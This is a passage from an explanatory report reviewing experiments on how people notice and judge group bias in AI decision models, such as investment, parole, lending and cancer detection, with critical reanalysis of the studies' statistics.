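Choices therefore can't show how many people noticed the bias. The share who choose the fair model depends on how many people notice the gap and on how many of those care enough to give up some profit:

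share choosing the fair model = (share who notice × share of them who choose it) + (share who don't notice × share of them who choose it)

Suppose everyone who misses the gap chooses the model with the higher average return. Then 40% of people choose the fair model if 80% notice the gap and half of them choose it, or if only 40% notice the gap and all of them choose it.

Some people may have noticed the gap and had a good reason to accept it. In Gaba and colleagues' follow-up on wordings and chart styles, the fair model always returned 50%. In some rounds, the biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, which was unequal but better for both. Only 26% of choices went to the fair model in those rounds. When the biased model instead returned 35% to one gender and 85% to the other, 58% of choices went to the fair model. The biased model's average return was 60% in both cases,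 so people were considering more than the average. They may have objected to the larger gap or wanted to avoid the 35% return.

Participants who did better on a short test of quantitative reasoning chose the fair model less often. The opposite would be more likely if the choice mainly measured whether people could spot the gap. Participants' explanations of their choices are more direct evidence of what they noticed. Some calculated the difference between men's and women's returns, which women did more often than men. Others compared averages or looked for the highest return for their own gender. This last strategy was more common with bar charts than with text, which fits Gaba and colleagues' explanation that text makes the gap easier to work out.

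The advantage of text didn't appear in the follow-up, where people chose the fair model 41.0% of the time with text and 42.7% with bar charts. Gaba and colleagues report this small reversal as statistically significant, but in their test they treated repeated resamplings of the same data as new observations. With about 205 people per format, a difference of less than 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

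The 15-point difference in the main experiment is too large to dismiss in this way. With roughly 660 people per format, it is more than five times its standard error, even on the most cautious assumption, that each person made the same choice in every round. Gaba and colleagues point out that the follow-up used only a few of the original returns, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that text makes people favour the fair model only for some sets of returns.

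### A warning that contradicts the chart

Gaba and colleagues then tested whether a written warning could override what people saw in a bar chart. They showed 209 people charts with no warning, with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above the biased model, or with the same warning above the fair model.

| Position of the warning | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| Above the biased model | 54.2% |
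| No warning | 38.0% |
| Above the fair model | 25.4% |

The false warning was easy to check, because the chart beneath it had two bars of equal height for men and women. It still reduced the fair model's share by about 13 points, almost as much as the true warning increased it. Some participants may have thought the warning referred to something the chart didn't show, which would be a sensible reason to avoid the model. Others may have relied on the warning without comparing the bars.

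If people's opinions change almost as much after a false warning that a model is biased as after a true one, a warning is useful only if its writer has measured the disparity correctly. Gaba and colleagues therefore recommend using such warnings with caution.

### A chart of ethnic bias in parole recommendations

Daish and colleagues went further than showing results by group, with a chart that showed an AI's overall ethnic bias and how much each feature contributed to it. A dashed red line marked the size and direction of the overall bias, and horizontal bars showed the features' contributions. When participants pointed at a bar, a note described the practical effect of that feature's bias.

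The chart was about the accuracy of the AI's recommendations to deny parole. Suppose the AI recommends denying parole to 10 white and 10 Black candidates, and 8 of the white candidates but 6 of the Black candidates would have reoffended. Its recommendations to deny parole are then 80% accurate for white candidates and 60% for Black candidates, a bias of 20 percentage points against Black candidates. The paper describes how to find each feature's contribution to this gap by shuffling the feature's values and measuring how the gap changes.

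The bias values in the experiment were random numbers, though, because the researchers had no access to a real parole model. The balanced recommendations were right half the time for every combination of race and sex. A chart could therefore show the AI as strongly biased against Black candidates even though its recommendations had no such bias. Someone who read the chart correctly would have formed a false belief about those recommendations.

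The 48 participants were Black and white Americans, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. They watched a short video explaining the chart, then answered questions about it while making their decisions. They identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues consider this a high degree of understanding, but participants still got the direction wrong in two out of five answers, and someone who corrects for bias in the wrong direction will make the disparity worse.

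The chart also made the system harder to use. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average rating of 75.8 when they made decisions alone, 72.8 when they had AI recommendations, and 65.2 when they had both recommendations and the bias chart. The drop from 72.8 to 65.2 was statistically significant.

### Did the bias chart make decisions fairer?

Daish and colleagues based their conclusion that the chart made decisions fairer on the gap between groups in each participant's decisions, such as the difference in how often the person denied parole to Black and white candidates. They averaged the gaps, ignoring their direction so that opposite biases in different people wouldn't cancel out.

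However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and the chart. Even an unbiased person will usually deny parole to one group somewhat more often by chance, and this gap tends to be larger when they make fewer decisions. With only four Black and four white candidates, someone could easily deny parole to three from one group and one from the other, a gap of 50 percentage points.

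The last row of the table, calculated for this report, shows the average gap for someone who tosses a fair coin to make every decision. All figures are in percentage points.

| Gap | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Parole denials, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
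| Parole denials, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Either measure, tossing a coin | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The coin's decisions are unbiased and don't depend on the chart, yet they appear to become fairer by about as much as the participants' did. For parole denials by race, the two sets of figures almost match. The participants' apparent improvement could therefore come entirely from the larger number of decisions. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but that finding is hard to reconcile with these figures.

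This doesn't prove that the chart had no effect. Chance variation could hide a small improvement, which the researchers could look for by comparing the same number of decisions from each condition. For now, the experiment is better evidence about how well people can read a bias chart than about whether it makes their decisions fairer.

The chart also appeared to make parole denials more accurate, but this result has a similar weakness. The average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the chart, although overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% figure is suspiciously low. Half of the candidates reoffended, so if participants were right about 60% of all candidates, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. Averaging each person's percentage can be misleading when some people deny parole only once or twice.

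### Text, scatterplots and unlabelled dots

A display can also break the data down by group without showing a model's results. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75. Participants decided whether algorithms for predicting reoffending and loan repayment should use certain features. For example, they could compare the ages of defendants of different races before deciding whether an algorithm should use age. Some read a written summary for each group, and others saw a scatterplot, which marks each person as a dot.

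Whether text made people more or less accepting depended on the feature. In the loan task, the published estimates imply that text multiplied the odds of accepting the use of age by about 0.4 and the odds of accepting the use of loan amount by about 2.2. Age, unlike loan amount, is a personal characteristic, and a written summary may have made people think more about whether it was appropriate to use.

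Some people struggled with scatterplots, especially when the plots were split by outcome, such as whether borrowers had repaid. Participants who saw the split plots were the least confident in their decisions, and several said they had trouble reading the plots. People who scored higher on a test of graph reading gave lower fairness ratings, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

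On average, women rated the features' fairness at 52.9 out of 100 and men at 65.3. This fits with the finding that women chose the fair investment model more often. However, the difference in ratings may not be reliable, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for it as for an unrelated comparison, and at least one of the two is probably a mistake. The study also can't show whether people detect a biased model, because participants judged the features before any model had used them.

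Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, removed even the names of the groups. Participants, who thought they were playing "Spot the Difference", saw plots of red and blue dots with no labels or scales and answered questions such as whether the two groups looked different. The aim was to let people without technical training flag possible disparities in data without being influenced by what they already believe about men and women.

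Tupakula and Shamsuddin divided employees into four categories by age and experience, and compared men's and women's salaries in each. The difference was statistically significant only for older, experienced employees (p = 0.036), and participants often flagged the plot for this category. They conclude that people's visual judgements can be a reliable early sign of bias.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how often they flagged each plot. If participants had picked one of the four plots at random, they would have had a 25% chance of choosing the one with the significant difference. That difference would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. The salary data also seem to contain an error, because the figures the paper gives as average salaries appear in another table as a model's prediction errors.

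People were also more likely to report a disparity when asked whether they noticed a difference than when asked whether the groups looked similar. Even a reliable answer would be hard to interpret as perceived bias, since participants didn't know that the dots represented salaries or that the colours represented men and women.

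## When people who see a gap call it unfair

A viewer who reads a disparity correctly still has to decide whether it is unfair. Someone who learns that a model detects cancer less accurately in one race than in another may call the model biased or conclude that the disease is harder to detect in that race. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined how people make this choice. They were interested in infra-marginality, a statistical problem that can produce a gap between groups even when a model holds everyone to the same standard.

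### One standard, different error rates

Suppose a bank can sort its applicants only into strong ones, 80% of whom would repay, and weak ones, 30% of whom would. It approves every strong applicant and refuses every weak one, whatever their sex. The only difference between the sexes is that 60 of the 100 men are strong, compared with 20 of the 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants, all approved | 60 | 20 |
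| Weak applicants, all refused | 40 | 80 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 16 (40%) |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would default | 12 (30%) | 4 (7%) |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 72% |

The base rates are 60% and 40%, as at Ana's bank, which approved 80% of repayers in each group. At this bank, the approval rates for repayers differ by 40 percentage points between the groups, so it fails equal opportunity, even though a man and a woman of the same kind always get the same decision.

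Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain that the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin, meaning the cutoff that people have to clear. Error rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the cutoff, so they depend on how many people of each kind a group contains. In data from Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If a court detained everyone with at least a 25% risk, it would wrongly detain a larger share of the Black defendants who would not reoffend. To equalise those shares, it would need cutoffs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. (The paper gives the 17% cutoff to Black defendants, but its argument works only if this stricter cutoff applies to white defendants.)

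The bank's table could also result from discrimination. The bank may be ignoring credit history, which would have identified some of the 24 weak female applicants who would repay. It would still be applying one cutoff to everyone, and the error rates would be the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that discriminates similarly, by judging applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. They also warn that arrest records can overstate the risk for groups that the police arrest more readily. Because of infra-marginality, a gap in error rates doesn't prove unfairness, but any particular gap may still be unfair.

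### Three cancer models

Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether people allow for this. Their participants answered 28 questions about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In the paper's example, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible final models, trained on both races, from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). The names in the table are not from the paper, and the last column assumes 100 patients of each race.

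| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and high | 88% | 88% | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Equal and average | 83% | 83% | 17 + 17 = 34 |
| Unequal | 88% | 78% | 12 + 22 = 34 |

The equal-and-high model should be an easy choice over the unequal model for anyone who cares about accuracy, equality or both, because it makes 10 fewer mistakes about Race B and no more about Race A. The equal-and-average model is equal partly because it is worse for Race A than the unequal model is.

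The questions combined seven versions of the separate models' accuracy with four versions of the amount of training data. The ratings depended on what participants knew about the separate models:

| Separate models' accuracy | Result |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The equal-and-high model rated significantly fairer than both others |
| Equal (both 90% or both 70%) | Both equal models rated fairer than the unequal one |
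| 10 points apart (such as 95% and 85%) | The unequal model had the highest average rating |

In the last case, the unequal model's lead over the equal-and-average model was statistically significant. Its lead over the equal-and-high model was less certain, with p-values below 0.1 in three of four comparisons. Overall accuracy made little difference, as participants responded much the same way to 95% and 85% as to 75% and 65%.

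The amount of training data seemed to matter too. In some questions, the hospital had 3 or 20 times as much data for Race A. When the Race A model was also more accurate, participants' ratings of the three final models didn't differ significantly. When it was less accurate despite the extra data, they rated the unequal model significantly higher in three of four comparisons.

This reasoning is sensible because more data usually improves a model. When the race with more data has the better model, the other race may be losing out only because the hospital has too few examples, a problem the hospital could fix. When the race with more data has the worse model, that race's cancers may be harder to detect. The paper's abstract reverses this result and describes the preference for unequal models as strongest when the gap was consistent with the data imbalance.

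### Who gave these answers

Tong and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn groups about data science. They wanted people who knew, for example, that the amount of training data can affect a model's performance. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7, and only 6 rated it below 4. People without this background might not connect a shortage of data with low accuracy, so the study is weak evidence of how lay people would respond.

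The researchers analysed ratings from only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. Of the rest, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded 109 for rushing, giving nearly the same rating throughout, or answering repeated questions inconsistently. These checks remove careless answers, but also people who were unsure what to think. The same 85 people gave all the ratings, but the researchers used statistical tests meant for separate groups, so the p-values are only a rough guide.

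### What a preference for the unequal model means

Tong and colleagues take their results as evidence that parity metrics are incomplete. A metric such as equal accuracy measures the size of a gap but not its cause, and participants seemed to care about the cause. On this view, a person's decision to accept a gap may be a better assessment of the model than the metric is.

Participants tended to prefer the unequal model even to the equal-and-high one, which was better for Race B and no worse for Race A. A belief that Race B's cancers are harder to detect could excuse a gap, but it isn't a reason to want one. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each final model by how far it departed from the separate models. Participants may also have doubted that a model could legitimately reach 88% for a race when a specialised model had reached only 78%. They could have preferred the unequal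 model for either reason without thinking the gap was justified.

Other research has found more support for parity. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cheng and colleagues found that lay people preferred equal error rates in a tool for predicting child maltreatment. In lending, people have preferred decisions that consider how likely each applicant is to repay. The setting or what participants knew about the groups may explain the difference.

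### When a wrong explanation sounds plausible

The opposing view is that people accept some gaps because they invent a cause for them. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed people charts of differences between groups in outcomes such as pay, without explaining why the groups differed. In the first experiment, 329 people saw the wages of restaurant staff in four groups and rated possible explanations from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Some explanations were personal, such as that one group "likely works harder" than another, and others were external, such as that one group works in more expensive restaurants.

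On average, 38% of participants agreed with the personal explanations. Agreement was 7 points higher among people who saw bar charts of the group averages than among those who saw a dot for each worker (d = 0.32). The dots showed the wide variation in wages within each group, which the bars hid. In two further experiments, with 434 and 281 people, agreement was also higher when the chart hid or understated this variation (d = 0.33 and 0.23 for the main comparisons).

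These effects are small, and participants agreed even more with external explanations, by about 16 points in the first experiment. So people don't always blame the group that is worse off. Holder and Xiong didn't ask whether the gaps were fair. Their experiments show that people will accept a cause the data doesn't support, but not that this makes them accept the gap.

Some evidence from hiring makes that further step plausible. A Schulich School of Business summary (2019) of a talk by the sociologist András Tilcsik describes findings that theories of discrimination can make stereotypes seem rational and so influence what decision-makers do. One such theory is statistical discrimination, where an employer or insurer uses group membership to predict something else, such as accident risk. *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours*, a research brief on the same work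 from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, warns managers against statistical discrimination because people tend to believe their perceptions of groups are accurate.

An explanation chart could itself suggest a wrong explanation for a gap. In the earlier simulation, the data under-reports women's incomes. A viewer who learned from a chart that the gap came from reported income could reason that people with low incomes are riskier borrowers, so the gap is fair. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the chart would be accurate and the reasoning sensible. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake about a women's college.

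The two views are compatible, because people can use information about causes well and still guess badly without it. Tong and colleagues didn't tell participants why the separate models differed, so there was no correct answer to check their judgements against. Simulated data would allow a better test, because researchers would know the true cause of each gap and could see whether people accepted only the justified gaps.

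Lima and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated groups equally, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured historically marginalised groups. People across the political spectrum approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring privileged groups. In hiring, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as highly as the one that treated groups equally, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the one that favoured privileged groups.

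Participants knew which kind of group the algorithm favoured but still disagreed about whether it was fair. Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling some participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust made no difference to their opinions of the algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. The algorithms were designed to treat similar people differently, so the results may not apply to a gap that a model produces by accident.

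### Expecting a loan

People may also judge a model by what it would do for them. After each scenario in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, participants said whether the model would probably give them a loan. They expected a loan in 52% of cases, and in 34% they expected a refusal but thought it would be the correct decision. Kaufman and colleagues call both responses "behavioral alignment".

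Aligned responses showed much lower perceived bias (d = −0.98) and much higher trust (d = 1.26) than unaligned ones. Assuming bell curves as before, a random aligned response would show less perceived bias than a random unaligned one about 76% of the time. The difference in perceived bias is about three times the effect of making the loan model fairer (d = −0.33). But if the two kinds of alignment didn't overlap, only about 14% of responses were unaligned, so this compares a large majority with a small, dissatisfied minority.

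Kaufman and colleagues conclude that favourable or agreeable outcomes can make people perceive less bias, whatever the model's actual fairness. That is possible, but the researchers didn't control what participants expected, so perceptions of bias could instead have affected which outcomes people expected or accepted. Someone who thinks a model is fair has more reason to expect a loan from it, or to accept a refusal. A woman who correctly notices that the model favours men has reason to call it biased and to expect a refusal, without self-interest affecting her judgement.

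General confidence in computers could also make people more optimistic about their own application and less suspicious of the model. The questions overlap too, since a participant who says that the model would be right to refuse them is already partly saying that it is fair.

### Passing or failing at random

Assigning outcomes at random removes most of these alternatives. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) did this with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers read about an algorithm that supposedly awarded the site's "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. The researchers then told them whether they had passed, supposedly based on their work history. They had chosen the results at random, and told participants so at the end.

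Before getting their result, participants saw the algorithm's error rates for different groups. One version showed rates close to 6% for every group, and the other showed unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue, so they had at least read it.

Failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (Cohen's d of roughly 0.7), while unequal error rates lowered it by only 0.41 points (d of roughly 0.3). The table shows the ratings that Wang and colleagues' statistical model predicts for someone who expected to pass.

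| Error rates | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal across groups | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Unequal across groups | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The unequal algorithm would therefore get higher fairness ratings from people who passed than the equal one would get from people who failed. If a bank asked applicants whether its loan model was fair, their answers could reflect its approval rate more than its treatment of women.

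Self-interest may not explain the whole effect of failing. About three-quarters of participants had expected to pass, and a worker who believes they deserve the qualification could reasonably see a "fail" as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. One of the six fairness items was about mistakes. But failing also lowered the ratings of people who had expected to fail (p = 0.02), and they had less reason to think the algorithm was wrong about them.

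The effect of failing was smallest among people with more than a bachelor's degree, who gave similar ratings whether they passed or failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people think beyond their own interests. But this group had only 70 people, and the researchers tested many such differences, so the result needs confirming.

Separately from the effect of results, people who had expected to pass gave fairness ratings about 0.7 points higher than those who had expected to fail. This is a correlation, like the one in the loan study, and it can arise when people notice a disparity. One participant commented that she expected to fail because, as a woman over 54, she belonged to two groups for which the algorithm made more errors. The experiment shows that a favourable outcome can raise fairness ratings, but not how much of the association in the loan study arose this way.

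Participants also judged the same unequal error rates differently depending on who had built the algorithm. Unequal errors lowered the predicted rating by about 1.1 points when an outside company had built it, but by only about 0.1 when the organisation's own computer scientists had. Both figures are for an algorithm with hand-written rules, no published details and no human review. Wang and colleagues suggest that people assumed an internal team had good reasons for the disparity, such as greater overall accuracy, though the description gave no such reasons.

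### Mistrust of the alternative

People's opinions of human decision-makers may also affect how fair an algorithm seems. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 187 Black and white Americans about how much they mistrusted the healthcare system's treatment of their ethnic group. A week later, participants imagined sending photographs of their skin to be checked for cancer by either an AI or a doctor. They rated the fairness of the decision from 1 to 7.

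| Medical mistrust | AI | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.18 | 5.99 | 0.81 |
| High | 4.81 | 5.17 | 0.36 |

People with low mistrust rated the AI as significantly less fair than the doctor. The difference wasn't significant among people with high mistrust, but that doesn't establish Lee and Rich's conclusion that this group saw the two as equally fair. This report calculated from the published averages and standard errors that the difference in the high-mistrust group could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.87, which includes the 0.81 found in the low-mistrust group. The gap between the two differences could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

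If the pattern is real, it comes mostly from lower opinions of doctors. The doctor's average rating was 0.82 points lower in the high-mistrust group, while the AI's was 0.37 points lower. A rating that seems to show acceptance of an algorithm may partly reflect a poor opinion of the alternative.

None of these participants saw any results by group, so their ratings had to come from what they already believed. In interviews with 21 people, Lee and Rich found that six thought an AI couldn't be unfair. Another six, all Black with medium or high mistrust, worried that it might be biased and wanted to know how accurate it was on darker skin. The answer would reveal any disparity in performance, but people who believed an AI couldn't be unfair had no reason to ask. One participant hadn't thought about fairness until she read a statement assuring her that the AI's designers had taken it into account,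 and the statement made her more worried.
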